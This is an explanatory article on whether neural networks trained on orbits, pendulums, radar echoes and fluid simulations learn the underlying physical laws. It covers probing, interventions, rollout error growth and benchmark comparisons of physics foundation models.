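# Do neural networks trained on physical data learn physical laws?

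## What are physical laws, and how are networks trained on physical data?

A physical law is a general rule, usually an equation, that connects measurable quantities such as force, mass and distance and holds for every system of a given kind. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers little by little until the function's outputs match a large collection of examples. Researchers have trained networks on planetary orbits, fluids, molecules and video, and the good ones predict what happens next very accurately. Researchers disagree about whether such a network has learned the law that produced the examples or has picked up rules that fit those examples and fail elsewhere.

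Planetary motion is a convenient test case because astronomers came to understand it in two stages. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note that Kepler found geometric patterns that precisely predict where the planets will be, and Newton later found laws that explain those patterns and apply to much else. (A foundation model is a large network trained once and then adapted to many tasks.) A network that predicts orbits could have learned patterns like Kepler's or laws like Newton's.

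### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's force

Johannes Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which no circular orbit would fit. He published two laws in 1609 and a third in 1619. NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* gives them in roughly these terms:

1. Each planet moves on an ellipse, a flattened circle, with the Sun at one of its two foci.
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun.
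3. The square of the time a planet takes to go round is proportional to the cube of its semi-major axis, which is half the longest diameter of the ellipse.

Kepler's third law can be checked against Mars, which takes 1.881 years to orbit the Sun and has a semi-major axis 1.524 times the Earth's. The square of 1.881 and the cube of 1.524 are both about 3.54.

Kepler's three laws describe the paths and timing of planets. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer fits an ellipse to several observations of it and follows that ellipse forward. The laws don't include mass or force, so they can't tell us how hard the Sun pulls on a spacecraft between the orbits of Earth and Mars, or what would happen to the Earth if the Sun were twice as heavy.

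Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) supplied the missing quantities. His second law of motion is

$$F = ma,$$

where $F$ is the force on a body, $m$ its mass and $a$ its acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. His law of gravitation gives the force between any two bodies:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant of nature. The force pulls each body straight towards the other, and doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, hence the name "inverse-square law". Combining the two equations for a planet of mass $m$ and a Sun of mass $M$ gives the planet an acceleration of $GM/r^2$, because $m$ cancels. A light planet's path around the Sun therefore gives almost no information about the planet's mass, even though the force on it is proportional to that mass.

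For circular orbits, the inverse-square law can be derived from Kepler's third law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* sets out the reasoning, which was available in the 1670s. A body on a circle of radius $r$ with period $T$ has an acceleration of $4\pi^2 r/T^2$. Substituting Kepler's third law, $T^2 = k r^3$, gives $4\pi^2/(k r^2)$, which falls off as the square of the distance. So the planetary data contained the form of the force, at least to a first approximation, but finding it required asking about forces. Comparing the acceleration with $GM/r^2$ also shows that $k = 4\pi^2/GM$. Kepler's constant therefore depends on the mass of the central body, and has one value for everything that orbits the Sun and another for the moons of Jupiter. NASA notes that astronomers now use this extended version of the third law to work out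 the masses of distant stars, planets and black holes.

The force law also applied to bodies and effects that the ellipses did not cover. Newton assumed that the pull he had inferred from the planets acts on comets too, and his calculated positions for the comet of 1723 agreed with the observed ones to within one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree. He also recognized that no planet can follow an exact ellipse, because the planets pull on one another and on the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that, on Newton's theory, each departure from the ellipse must come from some further force, which makes it a clue worth following up. A departure from a merely fitted curve might mean only that the curve was the wrong one.

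Newton's law did not initially stand out for the accuracy of its forecasts. Newton knew of seven methods for calculating planetary orbits, including Kepler's, and all were about equally accurate. His own theory initially accounted for only about half of the slow turning of the Moon's orbit, a discrepancy that Alexis-Claude Clairaut resolved two decades after Newton's death.

### State, trajectory and conserved quantity

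The state of a system is the set of quantities that determine how it will evolve. For a sun and its planets, these are the positions, velocities and masses. Positions alone are not enough, because a planet at rest and a planet moving sideways at the same spot will follow different paths. A system's trajectory is the sequence of its states, or of observations such as positions, over time.

Newton's laws do not give the trajectory directly. They give a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its own rates of change. With the Sun fixed at the origin and the planet at position $\vec r$, the equation is

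$$\frac{d^2\vec r}{dt^2} = -GM\,\frac{\vec r}{\|\vec r\|^3}.$$

The left side is the acceleration, and the right side is a vector of length $GM/r^2$ that points toward the Sun. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* explains that the initial positions, masses and velocities of several gravitating bodies completely determine their motion, but that in general no explicit formula gives their later positions. The usual method is to calculate the motion in small time steps, treating the force as constant during each one.

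*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) simulates orbits in units where $GM = 1$, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In an example of one step, the planet starts at $(1, 0)$ with velocity $(0, 1)$, the right speed for a circular orbit, and the time step is 0.1.

1. The distance to the Sun is 1, so the acceleration is $(-1, 0)$, towards the Sun.
2. The new velocity is $(0, 1) + 0.1 \times (-1, 0) = (-0.1, 1)$.
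3. The new position is $(1, 0) + 0.1 \times (-0.1, 1) = (0.99, 0.1)$.

The exact answer is $(0.9950, 0.0998)$, so the step has an error of about 0.005. Taking two steps of 0.05 instead halves the error. Repeating the procedure traces the whole orbit, and the same three lines of arithmetic work for a comet or a spacecraft, with only the starting state changed.

A conserved quantity is a function of the state that stays constant along a trajectory. Energy and angular momentum are the two that matter for orbits. Per unit of planet mass, the energy is $\tfrac12 v^2 - GM/r$, where $v$ is the speed, and the angular momentum is $x v_y - y v_x$, where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the components of velocity. Kepler's second law, that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, is equivalent to conservation of angular momentum. It holds for any force that points straight at the Sun, inverse-square or not,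 so a model whose planets obey it might still have the wrong law of gravity.

Checking conserved quantities also reveals errors that comparing positions misses. In the example, the energy starts at $-0.5$ and the angular momentum at 1. After the step above, they are $-0.49999$ and 1. Leonhard Euler's original method from the 1760s, described in Wanner's *Kepler, Newton and numerical analysis* (2010), moves the planet with its old velocity to $(1, 0.1)$, which is also about 0.005 from the true position. But the energy is now $-0.490$, two per cent off, and the angular momentum has risen to 1.01. Wanner also discusses a mirror image of the three-line calculation, with the position updated first and the force taken at the new position, and shows that it performs far better than Euler's method with no extra work. Two procedures with equal position errors after one step can behave very differently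 over a long run.

### Training on the next observation

A simulator of this kind can produce as many orbits as anyone wants, and the experimenter knows exactly which law generated them. The network usually receives much less. In the set-up that Liu and colleagues describe, its input is the list of positions recorded so far at regular intervals, and its output is a guess at the next one:

$$\hat{r}_{i+1} = f_\theta(\vec r_0, \vec r_1, \ldots, \vec r_i).$$

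Here $\vec r_0$ is the first recorded position, $\vec r_i$ is the latest, the hat marks a prediction, and $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters. Training adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the total squared distance between the predicted and true next positions, and repeats this many times on a large number of trajectories. The experimenter then measures the error on trajectories kept out of the training set. The data contain no forces or velocities, though two successive positions are enough to estimate a velocity.

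A common variant uses the same training method as language models. Researchers divide each coordinate into bins (Vafa and colleagues use 7,000) and treat each bin as a token, like a word in a text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The tokens for neighboring bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn even which positions are close to each other.

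Either kind of network can predict more than one step ahead by treating each prediction as a new observation and predicting again from it. This is called a rollout, and small errors can build up over its steps.

Two network designs come up repeatedly in this research. The first, the transformer, processes sequences and underlies most large language models. For each entry in a sequence, it computes how much weight to give each earlier entry, combines their information using those weights, and repeats this through many layers. Nothing in the design refers to space or force, and the network can access a planet's position from hundreds of steps ago as easily as its latest one.

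A graph network represents objects as nodes and computes a message for each connected pair. For a solar system, one small network would compute a message from the positions and masses of two bodies, and another would use the sum of a body's incoming messages to predict its change of motion. The pulls of separate bodies also add up in Newtonian gravity, so the designer has built some physics into the network before training.

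### Tools for examining a trained network

To learn more than the prediction error shows, researchers can either give the network a new task or examine its internals. Fine-tuning takes the first approach by further training an already trained network on a new, usually smaller, task. For example, an experimenter might take a network that predicts orbits and train it briefly to output the force on the planet instead. If the network had already learned something like Newton's law, it should need only a few examples to do this well. Vafa and colleagues based their orbit experiments on this expectation.

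To examine what a network has learned, researchers use its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A linear probe is essentially a weighted sum of these activations, fitted to recover a quantity such as the force. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 when the probe reproduces the quantity perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues point out that when the same activations allow several descriptions of the state, a probe cannot show which one the network relies on.

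An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The experimenter changes some activations, such as those that seem to encode distance from the Sun, and watches the output. If the predicted position shifts as it should for the changed distance, the network was probably using those activations as a distance. If the output stays the same, the probe had found activations that correlate with distance but don't affect the prediction.

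Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given data, combining variables with operations such as multiplication and division. Given the masses, distances and forces from a Newtonian simulation, it should recover $m_1 m_2/r^2$. The data can come from any source, including a network's predictions. If the forces are predicted by a network, the formula describes the network, which may follow a different rule.

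### One prediction, several procedures

Take the circular orbit again, and suppose a network has received the planet's positions up to and including $(1, 0)$. The one before that was $(0.9950, -0.0998)$. One way to get the next position uses only these two points and the force. Estimating the velocity from the last two positions turns the three-line calculation into a single formula,

$$\vec r_{i+1} = 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + h^2\,\vec a(\vec r_i),$$

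where $h$ is the time step and $\vec a(\vec r_i)$ the acceleration at the current position. The result is $(0.9950, 0.0998)$. Another way ignores forces. All the earlier positions lie on a circle of radius 1, each 0.1 radians further round than the last, so the next should be 0.1 radians further still. That gives $(0.9950, 0.0998)$ as well.

Liu and colleagues call a network that works in the first way Newtonian and one that works in the second way Keplerian, and they argue that accurate prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for having found the governing mechanism. A network could also interpolate between similar orbits from its training set, or apply one shortcut to nearly circular orbits and another to elongated ones. Such rules are heuristics, which predict well on familiar cases without following the law that generates them. Training on the next position penalises only wrong positions,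 so it does not directly favour the force calculation over an equally accurate heuristic.

The difference matters once conditions change. If the Sun's mass doubles, the force calculation needs only the new mass, while the curve-fitter needs new positions and a new fit. On ordinary test orbits, both would score almost perfectly, so such a score does not show which procedure a network is carrying out.

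## What would show that a network has learned a law?

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network that predicts accurately may have found a causal structure, captured a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or exploited an accident of its training data. Researchers use several criteria to tell these cases apart. The criteria are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a simple system that meets it without having learned a law.

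1. Accurate prediction on familiar cases. A table of recorded orbits, searched for the closest match, gives good predictions for any orbit near one of its entries. It fails for an orbit twice as large as any of them.
2. Correct prediction out of distribution, meaning outside the range of conditions that the training data cover. A program that fits an ellipse to a planet's recent positions works for orbits of any size. But it calculates no force, and it goes wrong when a second heavy planet pulls the first off its ellipse.
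3. A state that a probe can decode from the activations. A network with random weights can meet this criterion without having learned to predict anything.
4. Causal use of that state, so that changing the encoded value changes the prediction. Suppose a pendulum model encodes the angle $\theta$ and uses it to calculate the pull back towards the vertical, but makes the pull proportional to $\theta$ instead of $\sin\theta$. The pull is only 0.5 per cent too strong at 10 degrees, but 57 per cent too strong at 90 degrees.
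5. Consistency with the law over its whole domain of validity, the full range of conditions in which the law holds. An enormous table could list the pendulum's next state for every starting angle and speed on a fine grid. Anyone who wanted the force instead would need a second table.
6. Reuse on new tasks, which Vafa and colleagues test with their "inductive bias probe". A network might use one force calculation for planets, comets and spacecraft, yet spread it over thousands of weights that nobody can read as a formula.
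7. An explicit equation. People can check an equation by hand and apply it to new cases. It can still be wrong: a formula fitted only to small swings of the pendulum might contain $\theta$ where $\sin\theta$ belongs.

The criteria are only roughly ordered by strength, since meeting one does not guarantee meeting all the weaker ones. The ellipse-fitting program predicts unfamiliar orbits well even though it has no force to decode. A random network can have a decodable state without predicting anything.

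### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

Engineers use random networks with decodable states. *Reservoir observer enhanced with residual calibration and attention mechanism* (2026) describes a reservoir observer, in which the input layer and a large network with feedback are random and training adjusts only a final linear output. That output is effectively a linear probe. *Time Shifts to Reduce the Size of Reservoir Computers* (2022) tests an observer on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. The observer receives only the variable $x$ and has to output $z$. When this works, the random network has mixed recent inputs richly enough for the fitted output to recover $z$, even though nothing inside the network has adapted to the Lorenz equations.

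Some quantities are almost explicit in the input. A planet's velocity is roughly the difference between its last two positions divided by the time step. This is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe could recover velocity from the inputs alone.

To exclude such cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a decoded world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input. They also call for checking that the quantity is not a trivial consequence of the output the network was trained to give. The first check matters especially in physics because Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, if a system's state consists of $n$ numbers, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity contain the whole state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. For a pendulum, whose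 state is its angle and speed, five readings are enough. One possible control is to test whether the same probe does equally well on a random function of the input.

A network's predictions may not depend on a quantity even when the network has computed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in other sentences about 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. In a related experiment, the probe's accuracy was only 60 to 63 per cent for networks that started with random representations.

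*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that remove a property from a network's activations to test whether the network uses it. In one of them, removing properties that probes could read easily did not necessarily reduce the network's performance on its original task by much.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, report the same problem in physics. They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one, and a linear probe recovered the energy with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from a state with a different energy, and had the network make one prediction. If the network relied on that value, the correlation between the shift in its output and the energy difference should have been near 1, but it was −0.01. The correlation was −0.02 for a planet's energy and 0.06 for two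 conserved quantities inside Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters.

The pendulum's angle and speed already determine its next state, so a network can predict that state without using the energy. The activations may also encode energy along several directions at once, in which case overwriting one leaves the other copies in place. Liao and Cao acknowledge that their method can underestimate use for this reason, so a correlation near zero does not completely rule out that the network uses the energy. Still, their intervention distinguished two models that probes could not. Both encoded the right feature with an $R^2$ of 1.00, but their accuracy out of distribution differed by a factor of 7.2.

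### Testing a network against the Doppler law

A network that imitates a radar has had one of the more thorough examinations. When a person walks towards or away from a radar, the frequency of the echo shifts by

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the speed along the line to the radar, called the radial velocity, and $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. At 5.8 gigahertz the wavelength is about 5.2 centimetres, so walking straight at the radar at 1 metre per second shifts the echo by about 39 hertz.

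In *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026), Chen, Parker and Arora trained transformers on recordings of one man walking around a room with 53 reflective markers on his body. Cameras tracked the markers while a radar recorded the echo. The transformers learned to predict the echo's spectrum (its strength at each Doppler frequency) from one second of marker positions. The data don't list his velocity, but it can be calculated from successive positions.

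The researchers compared a full transformer with a version without attention across time and found similar average errors, 4.82 and 4.95 decibels. They then scaled the walker's velocity by factors from 0.1 to 1 and checked whether the predicted frequencies scaled with it. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant, the full transformer scored 0.92 and the version without attention across time scored −1.12. A much cruder network, with an error of 8.03 decibels, scored 0.65. Chen and colleagues suggest that this network was close to a linear function, so its output shrank with its input whether or not it had learned any physics.

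Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, turn this kind of check into a general procedure and add a search for the parts of the network responsible. It has five steps:

1. Convert the network's input into the law's input. The network receives positions and the law needs velocities, so the researchers calculate each marker's distance from the radar in successive frames and divide the change by the time between them.
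2. Convert both outputs into one shared observable, the average Doppler frequency of the whole body. For the network, this is the mean frequency of the predicted spectrum, weighted by power. For the law, it is the average of $2v/\lambda$ over the markers, weighted by how much of the body's surface each represents.
3. Create a family of counterfactual states, which are altered versions of the recorded motion. The researchers multiply every radial velocity by a factor $\alpha$ and leave the sideways motion alone. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the man approaches at half speed, and with $\alpha = -1$ he moves away instead.
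4. Compare the responses. For each $\alpha$, a fitted slope $m_f(\alpha)$ measures how much the network's frequencies have scaled relative to the original recording, and $m_g(\alpha)$ does the same for the law. The consistency score is
$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_\alpha \big(m_f(\alpha) - m_g(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha \big(m_g(\alpha) - \bar m_g\big)^2},$$
where $\bar m_g$ is the average of the law's slopes. A perfect match scores 1.
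5. Look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for the score. The researchers run the network on the original recording but copy in some activations from a run on the altered one. In the sufficiency test they copy only the circuit's activations and see whether the output changes as the law requires. In the necessity test they copy everything except the circuit's activations and see whether that change disappears.

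The test runs from $\alpha = -1.16$ to $1.16$ because the radar can resolve radial velocities only up to 2.6 metres per second, which is 1.16 times the highest body-averaged radial velocity in the training data (2.24 metres per second).

Over this range the network scored 0.988. A network whose output did not respond to the scaling would score about −2 if the factors were evenly spaced. Copying in nine of the network's 18 components recovered 91 per cent of the score, and just three, all in the part that processes time, recovered about half. When the researchers copied in everything except the nine, the score fell by 3.50, to about −2.5.

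Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network responded to sideways motion, which should produce no Doppler shift under the law. When they removed the radial motion and scaled the sideways motion, the network's output changed very little.

No single attention head in the circuit encoded radial velocity with an $R^2$ above 0.213, but together the circuit's heads reached 0.761. Copying only the attention patterns, which determine the frames that the network compares, preserved much more of the score than copying only the information taken from those frames. One important head attends mainly to the earliest frames of each second and another to the latest. Chen and colleagues infer that the network estimates velocity by comparing positions at different times. The probe results lack the comparison with raw positions that Li and colleagues' rule would require, so the copying results are stronger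 evidence here.

This is good evidence that the network follows the Doppler law for this walker and this radar. It is weaker evidence that the network follows the law across the law's whole domain, because the Doppler relation holds at speeds far above 2.6 metres per second and most of the tested range was covered in training. When the researchers extended $\alpha$ to ±2, the network departed from the law, and they could not tell whether the radar's limit or the training data was the cause.

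The results for reversed motion are also mixed. In the earlier study, a network of the same design gave the correct direction of shift in only about 70 per cent of frames. The slopes in *LAWFUL* give more weight to large shifts, so a network could score highly despite many errors on small ones. Chen and colleagues also note that they scaled the whole body's motion uniformly and have tried the method on only one law, a linear one that they supplied themselves.

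### Is correct prediction enough?

If a network predicted correctly at every speed, it may not matter which attention heads produced the predictions. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the details of how a model works are often irrelevant to what scientists can learn from it. A computer can calculate a factorial by two quite different procedures, and a climate scientist whose model needs factorials has no reason to care which one it uses. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house if too few neighbours are like them, works as well with coins on a checkerboard as on a computer.

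For Sullivan, the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents. She compares a network that recognises skin cancer with one that predicts many diseases from medical records. The two are equally opaque, but doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the first offers more understanding. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan overstates what such models explain. In Jensen's view, the models find dependencies in the data but leave the causal mechanism behind them uncertain. Kepler's laws had much the same status before Newton. However, Sullivan and Jensen are asking what scientists can understand by using a network, and a scientist might learn a lot from a network that had not itself learned the law.

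A mathematical result supports the behavioural view more directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can extract a world model from the choices of any agent that is competent at a wide enough range of goals with many steps, whatever its internal design. Here a world model is any sufficiently accurate approximation of the probabilities that an action will lead from one state to another. The method offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and infers from its choices which goal it is more likely to achieve. If the agent performs optimally on goals with up to 201 steps, the method recovers a probability of 0.5 to within 0.05.

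The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of complete observation. The original proof gives no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If a network predicts the next state correctly from every state, its outputs are already a world model in this sense, so no extraction is necessary.

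Li and colleagues reject that conclusion. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They also point out that people who argue about a network's internals often want to know whether it will perform as well outside the test.

Researchers disagree in the same way about language models. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 480 language researchers who split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They describe human understanding as a drive towards compressed, causal models, and give the progression from Ptolemy to Kepler to Newton as an example. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large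 Language Models*, set a similar standard for networks. The highest of their three levels of understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces memorised facts. But Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether a vast system of correlations could do everything that understanding does, and whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts if it could.

There is also good reason to be cautious about test scores. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" predicted many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing.

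The behavioural view is therefore strongest when the domain is explicit and the tests cover it. If the domain held only light planets around one unchanging Sun, a network that used Kepler's ellipses would not need a force to predict accurately. In a wider domain it would make wrong predictions, and tests could detect these without anyone looking inside the network. In practice, experimenters can test only some of the possible states, so internal evidence matters for the rest. If a network calculates $2v/\lambda$, there is reason to expect the right answer at a speed that nobody has tried. A large lookup table would give the right answer there only if someone had filled in that entry correctly.

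## What do long predictions and unfamiliar conditions reveal?

Networks are usually trained to predict a single step. In a rollout of several hundred steps, the network works from its own imperfect predictions, so the rollout already tests it under new conditions.

### How errors compound

Suppose a network makes a fresh error of at most $\epsilon$ at every step, and each step also multiplies any error already present by up to $L$. After two steps the error is at most $L\epsilon + \epsilon$, and after $n$ steps it is at most

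$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}.$$

*Small Models, Strong Priors* (Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris, 2026) uses this bound to explain why some of its simulators predict one step well and then diverge. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 for $L = 0.9$ and 138 for $L = 1.1$. For $L = 1$, the errors simply add, and the bound is 0.1.

In practice $\epsilon$ grows too. Once the predictions have drifted, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, and the network makes larger errors on them.

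A small average error can also hide errors that matter later. *PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) studied a chaotic partial differential equation, which describes how a quantity that varies over space changes with time. Any pattern in space is a sum of waves of different lengths. In these data the long waves are strong and the short ones very weak, so training on squared error almost ignores the short ones. But the equation makes waves of all lengths interact, so errors in the short waves gradually spread to the long ones.

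PDE-Refiner makes a first prediction and then improves it in several passes. Each pass adds weaker random noise than the last, and the network learns to identify and remove it. The noise hides any detail fainter than itself, so later passes work on fainter details. Rollouts stayed accurate for almost 100 seconds of simulated time, compared with 75 for the ordinary network. Quadrupling the ordinary network's size extended its accurate time by only 5 per cent. *PDESpectralRefiner (2025)* reports that on more complicated fluid flows the passes can weaken waves of all lengths.

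In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested physics foundation models, which are pretrained on many kinds of simulation. Across 160 pairings of a model with an equation, the error in the first predicted frame was nearly uncorrelated with the factor by which errors grew over ten frames (rank correlation 0.04). The Poseidon models had the largest first-frame errors on average and the slowest growth.

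### What chaos allows

In a chaotic system, errors grow even if the forecaster has the exact law. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, define the Lyapunov time as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which small differences grow. In one Lyapunov time a small difference grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.72. An initial error of $10^{-6}$ therefore becomes $10^{-6}e^t$ after $t$ Lyapunov times, and it reaches 1 when

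$$t = \ln 10^6 \approx 13.8.$$

If the initial error is about one millionth of the system's range of motion, the forecast becomes useless after about 14 Lyapunov times. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 6.9 Lyapunov times.

A network whose predicted trajectory is completely wrong after 14 Lyapunov times may still have learned the right law. Errors over the first few Lyapunov times are a fair comparison, because the initial error has not yet grown enough to dominate. Long-run statistics, such as how often the system visits each part of its range, are also fair, because the exact law reproduces them even after its predictions have diverged from the true trajectory.

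Zhang and Gilpin made both comparisons on 135 chaotic systems. They took forecasting models pretrained on huge collections of time series, gave them 512 past readings and had them predict the next 10 Lyapunov times. They also tested a very simple program that finds the closest earlier match to the most recent readings and copies what came next. This program beat every pretrained model on both short-term error and long-run statistics. It does well on the statistics because it replays real stretches of the system's motion, and it contains no law. Beating other models on both fair comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a law.

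### Stability without the law

Researchers can also train a network to be stable. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) describes learned simulators of water, sand and a sticky material called goop. Each particle is a node in a graph network, linked to its near neighbours, and the network predicts the particle's acceleration. For water in a container about 1 unit wide, the typical error was about 0.0001 units after one step and 0.1 units over predictions of 800 steps.

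To slow this growth, the researchers added small random errors, or noise, to the input velocities during training. They adjusted the target acceleration to cancel the error in the latest velocity. A moderate amount of noise gave the best rollouts, even though noise made one-step predictions worse. This training teaches the network to push a wrong velocity back towards a realistic value. Newton's laws contain no such correction, so under them the error would carry forward.

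Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained some networks to predict tomorrow's weather from today's and others to predict yesterday's. The forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and the backward predictions for 6.5 days. Physical equations for the atmosphere fail catastrophically when run backwards, because friction and mixing, which damp small disturbances in forward time, amplify them in reverse. The backward networks' stability must therefore come from something other than those equations.

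The forecasting networks also get the growth of small disturbances wrong. In the atmosphere, the smaller a disturbance is, the faster it grows at first, because errors in small eddies spread quickly to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In the networks, small and large disturbances grow at the same modest rate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade (2026)* found that four recent AI weather models also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly.

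Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the rapid error growth and blew up when run backwards, as the true equations do. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a second network, which was trained on only the slow variables at coarser time steps. The second network's errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. It forecast better despite being further from the full law, although it may have learned a useful approximate rule for the slow variables.

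### Failure with the right law

A failed rollout is equally hard to interpret. Lippe and colleagues compared methods on a turbulent two-dimensional flow by measuring how long each method's predictions kept a correlation above 0.8 with a reference simulation on a 2048 × 2048 grid.

| Method | Grid | Time above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver using the true equations | 64 × 64 | 2.8 |
| Solver using the true equations | 256 × 256 | 5.4 |
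| Solver using the true equations | 1024 × 1024 | 8.8 |
| Network trained on squared error | 64 × 64 | 9.7 |
| PDE-Refiner | 64 × 64 | 10.7 |

The solvers used the right equations, but their predictions became inaccurate sooner than the networks' because a coarse grid misrepresents the small eddies and the resulting errors accumulate. The networks trained on a reduced version of the fine simulation, so they could learn to compensate for the missing detail. In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found networks that outperformed the solver that produced their training data when both were compared with a more accurate solution.

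A useful control is to run the correct law at the network's resolution and time step, from equally imprecise starting states. If the law's predictions also fail, the network's failure is little evidence of what it has learned.

### Where current simulators stand

The Well is one of the main sources of test data, with about 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets, from fluids and sound to biology and astrophysics. Sankaran and colleagues compared networks on eight of its benchmarks. Their score divides the error by the natural variation across the field, so 0 is perfect and 1 is about as bad as predicting the field's average everywhere.

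Walrus, a physics foundation model with 1.2 billion parameters, had the best average rank for one-step prediction, 1.44. A network of 9.5 million parameters, designed around waves at several scales and trained separately on each benchmark, came second with 1.94. Its average rank worsened to 3.00 on steps 21 to 60. The small network did best on sound waves, where errors do not compound geometrically. On one such benchmark, its long-rollout error was 0.027, against 0.056 for Walrus. On a turbulent flow, Walrus's long-rollout error was 0.86, so its prediction of the actual trajectory was close to useless.

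In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) studied how errors grow. They fine-tuned four physics foundation models, trained two neural operators from scratch (networks that map one function, such as an initial flow, to another, such as a later flow), and tested all six on flows and chemical reactions. For each of 144 combinations of model, dataset and amount of training data, they measured the error over frames 10 to 20 and over a longer window, which ran from frame 10 to frame 100 in five of the six datasets and to frame 55 in the sixth. The error was larger over the longer window in 140 combinations, typically about twice as large. The number of combinations with an error below 1 fell from 104 to 53, and the largest error over the longer window was about $10^{12}$.

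Walrus had the lowest long-rollout error in 16 of 24 comparisons, but even with the most training data, its error on a fluid interacting with a solid structure rose from 0.11 to 0.74. For flow past a cylinder, the error of a neural operator trained from scratch on 64 simulations rose only from 0.004 to 0.015, while every pretrained model ended at about 0.5 or above. The cylinder test flows had the most extreme ratios of inertia to viscosity in the dataset, so this comparison tested unfamiliar conditions as well as long predictions. Other designs have reduced long-run errors but not eliminated them. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation (2026)* reports an error of 30 per cent after 20 steps, compared with 56 per cent for a competing network.

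### What counts as unfamiliar

An unfamiliar case can lie between the training cases, lie beyond their range, or involve a system with different objects. The first kind, interpolation, is the easiest to handle without learning a law. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a simulator on granular materials but left out friction angles from 30 to 55 degrees, and it still predicted accurately at those angles. A network could do this by blending the behaviour it had learned at smaller and larger angles.

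Predictions are harder when a parameter falls outside its training range, because blending training examples no longer helps. Chu and colleagues varied the complexity of the starting pattern and the time between frames but kept the equation the same. Familiar values in new combinations raised the average error to 2.6 times its level on the training combinations. Time gaps outside the training range raised it to 4.8 times, though the median was only 1.9, so a few very large errors pulled up the average. For waves, the error rose about ninefold even when the frames were closer together than in training and the field changed less between them. A harder task cannot explain that increase, which suggests the networks had learned rules tied to particular time steps.

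Graph networks have done well on scenes with more objects than they were trained on. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues ran one simulator for 5,000 steps on a scene with 34 times as many particles as in training and 32 times the area, and the water still moved plausibly. They judged these results mainly by eye. Much of the success comes from the network's design. It receives only relative positions and connects only nearby particles, so most groups of neighbouring particles in a larger tank resemble those in training. Still, the network learned a local rule that works in many arrangements, as a physical law does.

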